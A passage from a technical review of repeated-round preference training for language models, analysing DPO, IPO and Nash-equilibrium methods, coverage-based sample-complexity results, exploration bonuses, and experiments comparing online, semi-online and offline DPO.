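so α = 0 with η = 10 has the same fixed points as α = 0.8 with η = 2. On the rock-paper-scissors example, the first setting oscillates. The second multiplies small departures by √0.76, or 0.87, so the policy returns to the even mixture. Letting the reference follow the policy stabilises training here, because the smaller η cuts each step to a fifth of its previous size.

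The same calculation describes a round that covers only a fifth of the distance, in log odds, to its fixed-reference target. Stopping short of the exact solution, as real training does, therefore makes oscillation less likely. But at α = 1, no step is small enough to prevent instability. The first term in the instability condition is then 1, so any cycle in the preferences, combined with any amount of on-policy data, pushes the policy outwards.

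### Collapse does not require on-policy data

Strongly transitive preferences lead to entropy collapse instead of oscillation. The collapse is complete only at α = 1. For α below 1, Chen and colleagues give a lower bound on the top response's probability, and this bound approaches 1 as ηλ/(1−α) grows. They conclude that more on-policy sampling makes collapse worse.

The λ in that expression seems to be a mistake. In the update, η multiplies the average win rates, and λ affects only which opponents those rates are measured against. The proof instead multiplies the difference in win rates by ηλ. A fixed dataset (λ = 0) does cause drift, which that factor would rule out. For example, with the earlier Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 1 and 2, η = 10, and a uniform base model and dataset, the top response ends up with probability 0.87 at α = 0, 0.98 at α = 0.5 and more than 0.999 at α = 0.8. Fully on-policy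 data at α = 0 raises the first figure only to 0.89. The same researchers' theorem for DPO has η/(1−α), with no λ.

Mixing old data into each round therefore does little to prevent collapse when the labels have a clear order. Keeping the base model in the reference has far more effect. Old data are more useful against cycles, because λ appears in the condition for oscillation.

### Simulations on human ratings

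Chen and colleagues' simulations on HelpSteer ratings, which involved no language model, also covered preferences with cycles. People had rated each response in the dataset for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers took 7,497 sets of four responses to the same prompt. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and applied the logistic function to the difference between the two ratings. This gave the 4,924 strongly transitive tables and 118 with cycles, and they discarded the rest.

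They ran each table for 3,000 rounds from a uniform policy. On the cyclic tables, oscillations generally grew with α or ηλ, though by widely varying amounts. With DPO, η and λ had a strong effect and α had little. On the strongly transitive tables, a larger α or η reduced the final entropy, while a larger λ slightly raised it for both losses, which fits the corrected form of the collapse theorem. They also tested one table of each kind with each preference estimated from only five simulated comparisons. The policies still converged, collapsed or oscillated, but at large settings the timing differed greatly between runs.

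The simulations confirm that the exact updates behave roughly as the theory predicts on tables other than those in the proofs. They are much weaker evidence that human preferences are cyclic. The cycles arise because the researchers chose to judge different pairs by different attributes, and even then only 1.6% of the sets contained a cycle. If each comparison used a random attribute, as it might with a crowd of raters, the right probability for a pair would be the average over all five attributes, and cycles would probably be even rarer.

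Many published training loops cannot produce cycles because their reward model scores responses one at a time, which always yields a ranking. Its labels can cause collapse but not oscillation, unless the reward model changes between rounds. Cycles require a labeller that compares two responses directly, such as a person or a model acting as a pairwise judge.

### Aiming for an equilibrium

If preferences have no consistent ranking, "the best response" may not exist. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a different goal, a policy that no other policy beats more than half of the time. They treat training as a game between two policies, in which each player's payoff is its chance of winning the comparison. The goal is to find

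the policy π that maximises its lowest win rate against any policy π′

When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives "von Neumann winner" as another name for it. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move with equal probability, and in the earlier example it is to write A every time.

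Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer, so it can represent cyclic preferences. They also argue that it depends much less on the sampler, because it predicts each comparison separately instead of scoring each response against an average opponent. This is true with unlimited data, but a preference model trained on a finite dataset still has to extrapolate to responses unlike any in that dataset.

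To keep the policy near the base model, they subtract a KL penalty from each player's payoff. They proved that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π ∝ π₀ · exp(η · Pπ)

The penalised equilibrium is also the fixed point of fully on-policy IPO with a fixed reference, so the limit in the earlier table (0.54, 0.41 and 0.05) is the penalised equilibrium at η = 10. When exact IPO rounds oscillate on rock-paper-scissors, their fixed point is the equilibrium, but they fail to converge to it. The main Nash and self-play methods differ in how they deal with this problem.

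**Nash-MD**, from Munos and colleagues, pairs each response from the current policy with one from a geometric mix of the current and initial policies. The preference model's verdict serves as the reward, and the policy takes gradient steps to increase it. In the exact version, the mix is both the reference and the opponent:

π_{t+1} ∝ m_t · exp(η · Pm_t), where m_t ∝ π_t^α · π₀^(1−α)

Munos and colleagues proved that the last policy converges to the penalised equilibrium when the policy is a table of probabilities. They took the preference model as given. According to the survey, Ye and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to a preference model that belongs to a finite set of candidates. A variant called Nash-EMA uses a running average of past model weights as the opponent.

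**Online IPO** applies the IPO loss to pairs from the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues introduced it in 2024, together with **IPO-MD**, which draws the pairs from a mix of the current policy and the reference. With a fixed reference, the fixed point of online IPO is the penalised equilibrium. IPO-MD's fixed point, the best penalised response to the mix, lies between the one-shot IPO target and that equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats online IPO as a self-play policy gradient method and proves that its last policy converges with high probability. This is compatible with the oscillation result because the proof concerns gradient steps, which move the policy a little way before the opponent changes, while the oscillating policy solves each round completely.

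**SPPO** (self-play preference optimisation), from Wu and colleagues in 2024, uses the previous policy as both reference and opponent. For each sampled response y, it estimates the chance w(y) of beating the previous policy and minimises

( log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − η · (w(y) − ½) )²

Apart from an approximation to the normalising constant, the solution is π_{t+1} ∝ π_t · exp(η · Pπ_t). No term pulls the policy back to the base model, so a fixed point that gives every response some probability is an equilibrium of the game without the penalty. This update has α = 1 and λ = 1, so on rock-paper-scissors the latest policy spirals outwards at any step size, but the average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium if the steps are suitably small.

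**Direct Nash Optimization**, published by Rosset and colleagues the same year, reaches the same exact update with a different loss. It keeps DPO's logistic form but replaces the hard label for a pair with the probability σ(w(y) − w(y′)). The minimiser is again π_t · exp(η · Pπ_t), normalised, so in the exact version it is again the average that converges.

**INPO** (iterative Nash policy optimisation), from Zhang and colleagues (2024), restores the penalty for leaving the base model. It uses the IPO loss with m_t as the reference and pairs sampled from π_t. The rock-paper-scissors example used this arrangement with α = 0.8 and η = 2, which converges, whereas one large fixed-reference step oscillates. The fixed point is the penalised equilibrium at strength η/(1−α), and the last policy converges to it if the steps are small enough.

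| Method | Reference in the exact update | Opponent | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | π₀ | π_t | Last policy, with small steps |
| Nash-MD | Mix of π_t and π₀ | The same mix | Last policy |
| SPPO, Direct Nash Optimization | π_t | π_t | Average of the policies |
| INPO | Mix of π_t and π₀ | π_t | Last policy, with small steps |

The last column matters because an average of policies is awkward to deploy, since a developer would have to store the model from every round and pick one at random for each prompt. Averaging the weights takes less storage but generally gives a different policy. Munos and colleagues make the need to store every model one of their main arguments for Nash-MD. Li, Zhang and colleagues put SPPO and INPO in the same framework as the imitation method SPIN. They define their measure of distance from equilibrium in terms of the average policy, so a small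 distance need not mean that the model from the final round is good.

The 2025 paper on online IPO also found a possible limit to the method's stability and proposed a remedy, Nash Prox, which is a proximal point method. Proximal point methods solve a series of easier problems, each with a penalty for leaving the previous solution. In repeated preference training, this means keeping the reference fixed until the policy settles, and only then moving it to follow the policy. In the rock-paper-scissors example with η = 5, the timing of these moves determines whether the policy spirals away from equilibrium or towards it. Moving the reference after every exact round multiplies a small departure from equilibrium by 1.32 each time, while letting the policy settle before each move multiplies it by 0.76.

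### Whether an equilibrium is the right goal

The first argument for an equilibrium is that a high average score does not guarantee many wins, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, as Munos and colleagues point out. Against an opponent that always scores 0, a policy that always scores 1 wins 73% of comparisons. A policy that scores 10 a fifth of the time and −1 otherwise has a higher average, 1.2, but wins only 42%. If the aim is to write the preferred response as often as possible, the win rate is the better objective.

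The opponent need not be the worst possible one, since developers usually measure a model against a fixed baseline. If the baseline writes A, B and C equally often, always writing B wins 63% of comparisons, whereas the equilibrium policy without a penalty always writes A and wins 53%. Even against A, its strongest opponent, B loses only 55% of the time. A user choosing between the new model and the baseline therefore has good reason to prefer a model that writes B.

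B's advantage, however, depends on how bad the baseline is. It disappears once C makes up less than a ninth of the baseline's responses, and competing models get better over time. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons whatever the opponent writes. That guarantee is valuable when nobody knows the future competition, but in this example the equilibrium policy's win rate against the developer's current opponent is ten percentage points lower than B's.

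Munos and colleagues also argue that an equilibrium represents diverse preferences better than maximising a Bradley–Terry score does. Their example has three responses and three groups of nearly equal size. Each group strongly prefers one response to another, and together these preferences form a cycle. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of about one third, and these probabilities change smoothly with the group sizes. Maximising a Bradley–Terry score picks a single response, and a tiny change in group sizes can change which one.

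This comparison is unfair to standard RLHF because it leaves out the KL penalty. If one group is one percentage point smaller than a third of the population and the other two share the difference, the fitted scores differ by only about 0.02. With β = 0.1 and a uniform base model, the penalised optimum gives the responses probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The argument is stronger against repeated rounds that update the reference but keep the same reward model, because such differences then compound.

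An equilibrium preserves diversity only where preferences cycle. If one response beats each of the others with probability 0.51, the equilibrium without a penalty always produces that response, and the 49% of judgements against it have no effect. Chen and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues (2025) with the more general result that the equilibrium uses only responses in the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. When the labels follow a single score, that group contains only the top response, and the equilibrium is the same policy that compounding approaches.

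Even when a cycle is real, a random mixture may be a poor way to handle disagreement. In Munos and colleagues' example, a model told which group each user belongs to could always give the response that group prefers, while the even mixture does so a third of the time. The cycle exists only because the preference model is given the prompt but no information about the user, so asking users what they want, or training on information about them, would address the cause.

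An equilibrium is easier to justify as protection against unknown opponents than as a way to respect minority preferences. How well those preferences are respected usually depends more on the weight of the KL penalty than on the choice between a Nash loss and an ordinary one.

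## Statistical theory of why fresh data help

When the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reference model stays fixed, every round of DPO has the same target policy. Fresh responses can then help only by bringing the trained policy closer to that target with the same number of labels. How much they help depends on coverage, which is how much information the sampler's responses provide about the responses the target policy favours.

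### A good response that the base model rarely writes

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The base model writes A once in 10,000 attempts and B otherwise, but A's score is one point higher. With β = 0.1, the target policy's odds of writing A are about 22,000 times the base model's, so it writes A 69% of the time.

Only pairs that compare A with B carry information about the difference in their scores. Estimating that difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 such pairs. If the base model writes the responses, one pair in 5,000 compares A with B, so the estimate takes about 2.5 million pairs in total. If the target policy writes them, 43% of pairs compare A with B, and about 1,200 pairs are enough.

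Nobody can sample from the target policy at the start, but one round of training can produce a policy much closer to it. Suppose the first round has 50,000 pairs from the base model, ten of them compare A with B, and A wins seven. The estimate is crude, but exact training on it gives a policy that produces A 32% of the time. In the second round, 44% of pairs are informative, so little more than a thousand second-round pairs give the accuracy that would have required 2.5 million pairs from the base model.

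The first round can also go wrong, because A has about a 3% chance of losing at least six of the ten comparisons. If that happened, exact training would make A rarer than one response in 500,000, and later rounds would hardly ever produce the comparison that could correct the mistake. On-policy training therefore needs a first batch large enough for the better response to win most of its comparisons.

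Kim and colleagues measure coverage through features, the numerical properties the policy uses to compute a response's probability. Their coefficient C is the smallest number by which the sampler's feature variance can be multiplied to match or exceed the target policy's in every direction. In the example, C is about 2,100, which is also the ratio of 2.5 million pairs to 1,200.

Features let a model learn about responses that never appear in the data, as long as they resemble responses that do. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of any response outside the dataset unchanged. This cannot be literally true of a language model, because the same weights determine the probabilities of all its responses.

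### What no learner can get from base-model samples

Kim and colleagues compare offline and on-policy training under assumptions that make proofs possible. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the labels are exact in the sense that the labeller picks each response with its true preference probability. Policies have the linear softmax form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y))

where φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d features and training adjusts only the weights θ. The target has this form too, with weights θ⋆ no further than R from zero. Because a target policy's log ratios are scores divided by β, R is roughly the size of the scores divided by β. The reference stays at π₀, and each round finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss on that round's pairs. A real language model changes its features as it learns, so the linear form is a considerable simplification.

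Their lower bound applies to any learner that has only n labelled pairs from the base model. To prove it, they construct a base model that puts most of its probability on very few responses, and a family of possible targets that spread their probability almost evenly. Telling these targets apart requires comparisons with responses that the base model rarely writes. In this worst case, no method can bring the expected error in θ below about √(C/n), so reaching an error of ε requires at least about C/ε² pairs.

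The bound restricts where the labelled responses come from but allows any training algorithm. It therefore covers a loop that samples fresh responses from the latest policy but labels them with a reward model fitted to the original n pairs, because everything in that loop derives from the same n labels. A dataset written by another model may have better or worse coverage than the base model.

### How the error shrinks over on-policy rounds

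An on-policy learner can ask for labels on its new responses. Let r_k be a bound on the distance between the policy's weights and θ⋆ after k rounds, and let C(r) be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance r of it. Kim and colleagues prove that a round of n pairs shrinks the bound to roughly

r_{k+1}² ≈ R² · C(r_k) / n

if β is about 1/R. Every policy in the smaller region covers the target better than the worst policy in the larger one, so the next batch is more informative and the region shrinks again.

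For example, suppose R = 5, C(r) = e^{2r} (Kim and colleagues' crude upper bound), and the remaining constants are one. Coverage then starts at about 22,000. With 100,000 pairs per round, the bound on the error falls from 5 to 2.3, 0.17, 0.019 and 0.016. By the third round coverage is close to 1, and the remaining error is ordinary sampling noise of about R/√n.

The total number of pairs is roughly C·ln(R/ε) + R²/ε², where C is the initial coverage. With the same R and C, the two approaches need:

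| Error ε | Offline, C/ε² | On-policy, C·ln(R/ε) + R²/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 35,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 89,000 |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 390,000 |
| 0.001 | 22 billion | 25 million |

On-policy training has no advantage when a rough answer is enough, because both learners need about C pairs to learn anything. After that, each gain in accuracy requires the offline learner to collect more pairs in proportion to C. Kim and colleagues call the separation exponential, which is right for the factor that multiplies C (ln(1/ε) on-policy, 1/ε² offline). But the total saving is not exponential in the accuracy, because once ε is small, the pair counts in both columns grow as 1/ε² and the ratio between them levels off at C/R², or about 880 here.

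The table also leaves out large factors. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the on-policy guarantee includes 52·e^{4βR}·d/λ and some logarithms, where λ is the target policy's feature variance in its least varied direction. Since λ cannot exceed 1/d, 100 features and βR = 1 would multiply the number of pairs required by at least 28 million. The factors are this large because the proof is general, and actual training may need far fewer pairs. The result shows how the number of pairs needed grows with accuracy and coverage, but a developer could not use it to set a labelling budget.

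A corollary is that the batches need not be equal if coverage improves fast enough as the policy nears the target. The first should be large because coverage is poor, the middle ones can be smaller, and the last should be large again because it determines the final accuracy. Most published loops instead split their prompts evenly between rounds.

### Two rounds with a designed sampler

The initial C pairs are needed because the base model determines which responses get compared. In the two-response example, a developer who could request comparisons of A with B directly would need about 500 labels and no coverage. Kim and colleagues generalise this idea with a hybrid sampler, which takes half of its data from the current policy and half from a distribution computed before training.

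They build that distribution with G-optimal design, a classical method for choosing experiments to minimise the uncertainty of the least certain prediction. For each prompt, they find the mix of responses that best determines every other response's features. A second design problem sets how often to use each prompt. After the first round, no response's score can be badly wrong, so the resulting policy covers the target well. The second round draws half its data from that policy and refines the estimate where the target has most of its probability.

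Two rounds of about dR²/ε² pairs each are enough, up to logarithmic factors, with no dependence on C or λ. The guarantee measures error by its effect on the target policy's responses, so it is not directly comparable with the figures in the table.

The method would be difficult to apply to a language model. The design requires features for every possible response to every prompt, and nobody can list all the responses. The labeller would also have to judge text that no current model would write. Neither of Kim and colleagues' two language-model experiments uses the hybrid sampler.

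### Exploration bonuses

Other researchers hold that sampling from the policy is not enough, because a response that the policy never writes gets no labels, however many rounds there are. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove a version of this when there are only two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a base model from which online DPO has a constant probability of staying well short of the optimum for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds of one pair each. This bound rises from about six pairs at β = 0.05 to about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

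Their method, XPO, changes online DPO in two ways. Each pair consists of one response from the current policy and one from the base model, and the loss gains a term

α · Σ log π(ỹ)

summed over all the base-model responses ỹ drawn so far. Minimising this term moves probability away from what the base model usually writes. It acts as a form of optimism, the principle of trying whatever could still turn out to be best. At the exact DPO solution, a response's implicit reward is its score minus β log Z(x). Giving familiar responses a lower implicit reward therefore corresponds to a higher estimate of Z(x), and so of the reward available elsewhere.

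In the two-response example, the bonus raises the probability of A until the policy generates it. The other response in the pair comes from the base model and is almost certainly B, so the comparison is informative. If both responses came from a policy that had moved entirely to A, the pair would contain A twice and the label would provide no information.

The number of samples XPO needs depends on coverability, the coverage that the best possible sampler would provide, regardless of the base model's coverage. With two responses, coverability is at most 2, whereas C was 2,100. With language it could be enormous, because a model can move probability to countless rare responses, nearly all of them useless. The guarantee also assumes an exact solution to a non-convex problem that Xie and colleagues expect to get harder as β falls. It includes a factor that grows as e^{4R_max}, where R_max is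 the range of the scores. For a range of five points, that factor is 485 million. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) is part of later work that tries to remove this exponential dependence. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), that work does so by measuring regret in preferences instead of rewards.

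Researchers also disagree about whether the bonuses work as intended. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues that the theory behind XPO and two similar methods does not produce real optimism. The experimental evidence is also thin. Xie and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model for three rounds with and without the bonus. With the bonus, the length-controlled win rate was slightly lower after the first round (22.1% against 23.3%) and higher after the third (29.4% against 27.3%), but they warn that a different random seed can change these scores by three or four points. *RLHF Workflow* uses no bonus but picks the best and worst of eight responses. Its final model scored 31.7% with four times as many samples, though it did worse than XPO on a second chat benchmark.

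An earlier paper, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) by Xiong, Dong and colleagues, used optimism for online data and pessimism for offline data. According to Kim and colleagues, its exploration algorithm needs batches of about d/ε² pairs, but it also needs a number of rounds that grows with d and a new exploration policy in each round. Xie and colleagues say that its hybrid setting still requires good coverage from the base model.

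Kim and colleagues' result is compatible with Xie and colleagues' lower bound, because the first assumes that each batch has at least about C pairs and the second applies to smaller batches. On-policy sampling should be enough for refining behaviour that the base model already shows occasionally. It would probably never find a proof or program that the model would write once in a billion attempts, so the case for exploration is much stronger there.

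### Fresh responses without fresh labels

Kim and colleagues' on-policy learner gets new information from the true labeller in every round, but many training loops use a reward model fitted once, before the first round. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why such loops should help at all if the reward model learned from the same pairs that offline DPO would use. Processing data cannot add information to it, so the reward model's labels contain no information that was not already in the original pairs.

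They prove that fitting a reward model and optimising against it gives the DPO solution, regardless of the coverage or amount of data, if reward models and policies can represent the same set of scores and every training stage finds its exact optimum. In their experiments, however, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed roughly constant when they reduced the preference data. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and formed pairs from those the reward model scored highest and lowest. The reward model had the same starting checkpoint and training data as the offline DPO policy, and both versions of DPO used the same settings and number of updates.

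Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple scoring rule from fewer examples. The online stage then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the number of prompts with fresh responses barely helped, which counts against the idea that more on-policy samples are useful in themselves.

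They also predicted that the advantage would disappear where judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, online training gained about one percentage point at most. It gained nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary. The ROUGE-L result could also be due to poor labels from the reward model, which had to predict overlap with a text it could not see.

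Kim and colleagues' lower bound still applies to these loops, but it concerns the best possible learner on the hardest problem. Offline DPO may do worse than the bound on an ordinary problem, so a reward model could still extract more from the same labels.

### When DPO reduces to supervised training

In another common arrangement, the chosen responses come from a fixed set of good answers, and the current policy generates only the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues show that, for small β, online DPO on such pairs is almost the same as supervised training on the chosen responses.

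The DPO gradient weights each pair by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order, which is close to ½ for every pair when β is small. If the rejected responses are sampled from the policy itself, their share of the gradient then averages to zero, because a policy's probabilities sum to one and the gradient of log π therefore averages to zero over its own responses. The remaining gradient raises the probability of the chosen responses, subject to a weak KL penalty. Swamy and colleagues prove an exact version of this result for a variant of SPIN with a linear loss.

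The approximation holds only while β times the difference in log ratios is small, and this product may not stay small. Long responses can reach a difference of 50, and at β = 0.1 the probability of the wrong order is then below 0.01.

Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. With UltraFeedback prompts, online DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised training on the same chosen responses. With the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. They describe the results as nearly identical, though online DPO scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons across five benchmarks. In another experiment, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% at the same average quality of chosen responses. This increase is hard to reconcile with their view that rejected responses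 matter little.

The theorem does not cover ordinary iterative DPO, in which both responses come from the policy, but a similar identity holds at the start of a round. If the policy equals the reference model and the labeller picks the winner of two samples, the average gradients of the winner's and loser's log probabilities are exact opposites. On average, the first update therefore has the same direction as supervised training on the winners. These winners improve as the policy does, so the quality of a fixed dataset does not limit them.

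### Kim and colleagues' experiments

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on two tasks. For summarisation, they trained a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters for five rounds, using a larger Pythia reward model to label two responses per prompt. The offline baseline made five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model's win rate and reward rose well above those of the baseline, which stopped improving early and then declined.

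For general chat, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts for three rounds, with β = 0.05 and a public reward model. They also tested preference distillation. Their theory predicts that distillation's noise-free labels make the error fall as 1/n instead of 1/√n, down to a floor set by the reward model's mistakes.

| Length-controlled win rate (%) | Offline, 3 passes | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
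|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 |

The untrained model scored 32.0%. On-policy DPO scored lower than offline DPO after one round but overtook it in the second. Distillation never beat ordinary DPO on this measure, despite its better theoretical rate. With reward calibration, the proposed remedy for compounding under a moving reference, the score rose from 39.0% to 44.1% over five rounds. On two other benchmarks, offline DPO still scored higher than the third round of on-policy DPO: ARC (65.6% against 64.5%) and TruthfulQA (57.2% against 55.5%).

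These results agree with the theory but do not test its rates. Three scores are too few to identify exponential convergence, and in the summarisation runs the labels followed the reward scores instead of the random choices that the proofs assume. The on-policy runs also received new labels each round, so by the end of the chat experiment they had used about three times as many labelled pairs as one round provides. A baseline with three separate batches of new responses from the base model would have shown how much of the gain came from better coverage and how much from more data.

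## Experiments comparing repeated rounds with one-shot DPO

An experiment to isolate the value of fresh responses would change only how often the generator is updated to match the policy. Lanchantin and colleagues came closest to this in 2025. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, with intervals between updates ranging from one step (fully online) to infinity (one-shot DPO).

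The comparison covered two tasks. The first used mathematics problems with known answers, and a program checked each solution. The second used 1,000 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, and a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, picked the best and worst responses to each. Within each task, all the DPO runs used the same prompts, labeller, learning rate, batch size and β.

Their offline run is a stronger baseline than most because the starting model generated the responses used in it. That model also seems to have kept generating new responses throughout the run, using its original weights. If so, the offline policy was trained on about as many labelled pairs as the online one, unlike the offline baseline in Kim and colleagues' chat experiment.

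Lanchantin and colleagues also trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

### Mathematics: most of the benefit at an interval of 100 steps

The table gives percentage accuracy on Math500 (500 competition problems), NuminaMath (1,980 held-out problems from the collection used for training), and AMC23 (40 problems from an American school competition).

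| Training | Interval s | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | infinite | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 (6.3 of 11.3 points) and a little under half on NuminaMath (2.5 of 5.7). Updating the generator every 100 steps was enough to achieve the rest. The small differences between intervals of 100, 10 and 1 steps show no trend, and the reported errors on Math500 are about 1.2 points. Those errors measure variation between answers sampled from one trained model, so repeating the training could produce larger differences.

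The offline run also kept the starting model as its reference, while the semi-online and online runs replaced the reference whenever they updated the generator. A moving reference compounds the update, so the online runs had a more extreme target policy. Some of the five-point gap on Math500 may therefore come from a weaker penalty, and an offline run with a smaller β would have helped to show how much. Lanchantin and colleagues moved the reference because online training on mathematics was more likely to collapse into very short answers when the reference stayed fixed.

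### Instruction following with a fixed reference

The reference model stayed fixed in every run on the second task, so these results are better evidence that fresh responses matter. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard both measure how often a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline model's. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
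|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The original table swaps its two middle column headings, as a comparison with another table in the same paper shows. The order here is corrected. The mistake also affects the paper's summary, which puts online DPO's relative advantage over offline DPO at 56.6% on AlpacaEval and 45.6% on Arena-Hard. The corrected figures are about 58% and 44%.

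Online DPO beat offline DPO by 23 to 30 points on AlpacaEval and by 12 to 22 on Arena-Hard. Semi-online training came close to online training on most measures, although GPT-4o scored the s = 10 model seven points lower on Arena-Hard. An interval of 100 steps between updates, which worked well for mathematics, was unstable here. It would have meant about three passes through the prompts before each update.

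The win rates probably exaggerate the improvement in quality. With GPT-4o as judge, the online model had a higher win rate than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model nearly nine times its size, on AlpacaEval (62.8% versus 43.5%) but a lower one on Arena-Hard (50.4% versus 56.4%). The online model's accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Lanchantin and colleagues give no mathematics score for the offline model, so it is unclear whether offline DPO caused a similar loss.

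Responses also grew longer in the online and semi-online runs, because the reward model scores longer responses higher. To limit this effect, the researchers trained for 1,500 steps and kept the checkpoint with the highest length-normalised reward on 470 held-out prompts. This rule uses the same reward model that labelled the training pairs, so it may favour the policy that best fits that model's preferences. However, offline DPO also did worst of the trained models when judged by GPT-4, which is independent of the reward model.

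### Self-generated responses in a single round

One-shot DPO can also use responses close to the policy, if the base model writes them just before training. Shen and colleagues measured how much this helps in 2024, using Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained for one pass over 60,000 pairs, with prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several other models had written the responses.

| Responses | Labeller | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
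|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | GPT-4 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 1,664 |
| External | PairRM | 20.8 | 16.4 | 1,623 |
| Self-generated | PairRM | 23.7 | 25.2 | 2,198 |

Replacing GPT-4's labels with PairRM's made almost no difference. Replacing the external responses with the model's own raised the raw win rate by 8.8 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 2.9. The model's answers became 35% longer, which accounts for much of the raw increase.

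The last two runs used the same prompts, labeller, number of pairs, training settings and judge. Their responses differed in quality as well as source, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of closeness to the policy. The difference in closeness was large, though, as the untrained model gave each token of its own chosen responses an average probability of about 0.76, compared with 0.32 for the external ones.

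Self-generated responses also need a competent labeller. The length-controlled win rate was 21.0% when the model being trained ranked its own responses and 20.5% when Mixtral-8x7B ranked them. Both are about the same as the win rate from training on external responses.

Many comparisons of iterative and one-shot DPO use an external dataset for the one-shot run. Their results therefore combine the benefit of switching to self-generated responses, which needs only one round, with the benefit of refreshing those responses in later rounds. Pan and colleagues describe generating a batch of on-policy responses before training as a practical compromise between offline and fully online methods.

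### More rounds from the same amount of data

When Shen and colleagues split a fixed number of pairs into more rounds, the model reached a higher peak score and trained more stably, though adding still more rounds eventually brought little improvement. Responses became longer over the rounds, and the researchers warn that this can eventually reduce performance.

Each new round updated the generator and the reference model together and restarted the learning-rate schedule with a warm-up. The runs with more rounds may have done better partly because updating the reference model let them move further from the base model.

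A comparison that aims for equal data may not quite achieve it. In *Humanline* (2025), the online and offline DPO runs use the same reward model and about the same number of pairs. But the online run discards about 18% of its pairs because their two reward scores are too close, and uses 22% more prompts to make up for it. *Humanline* acknowledges that the extra variety of prompts may help online DPO.

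### Four rounds of reasoning training

Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat in rounds on three sets of questions with known answers: GSM8K (primary-school word problems), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). In each GSM8K round, the model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, forming up to ten pairs per problem. Each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the reference. The loss was DPO plus an NLL term.

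| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| One-shot DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Round 1, with NLL term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | | |

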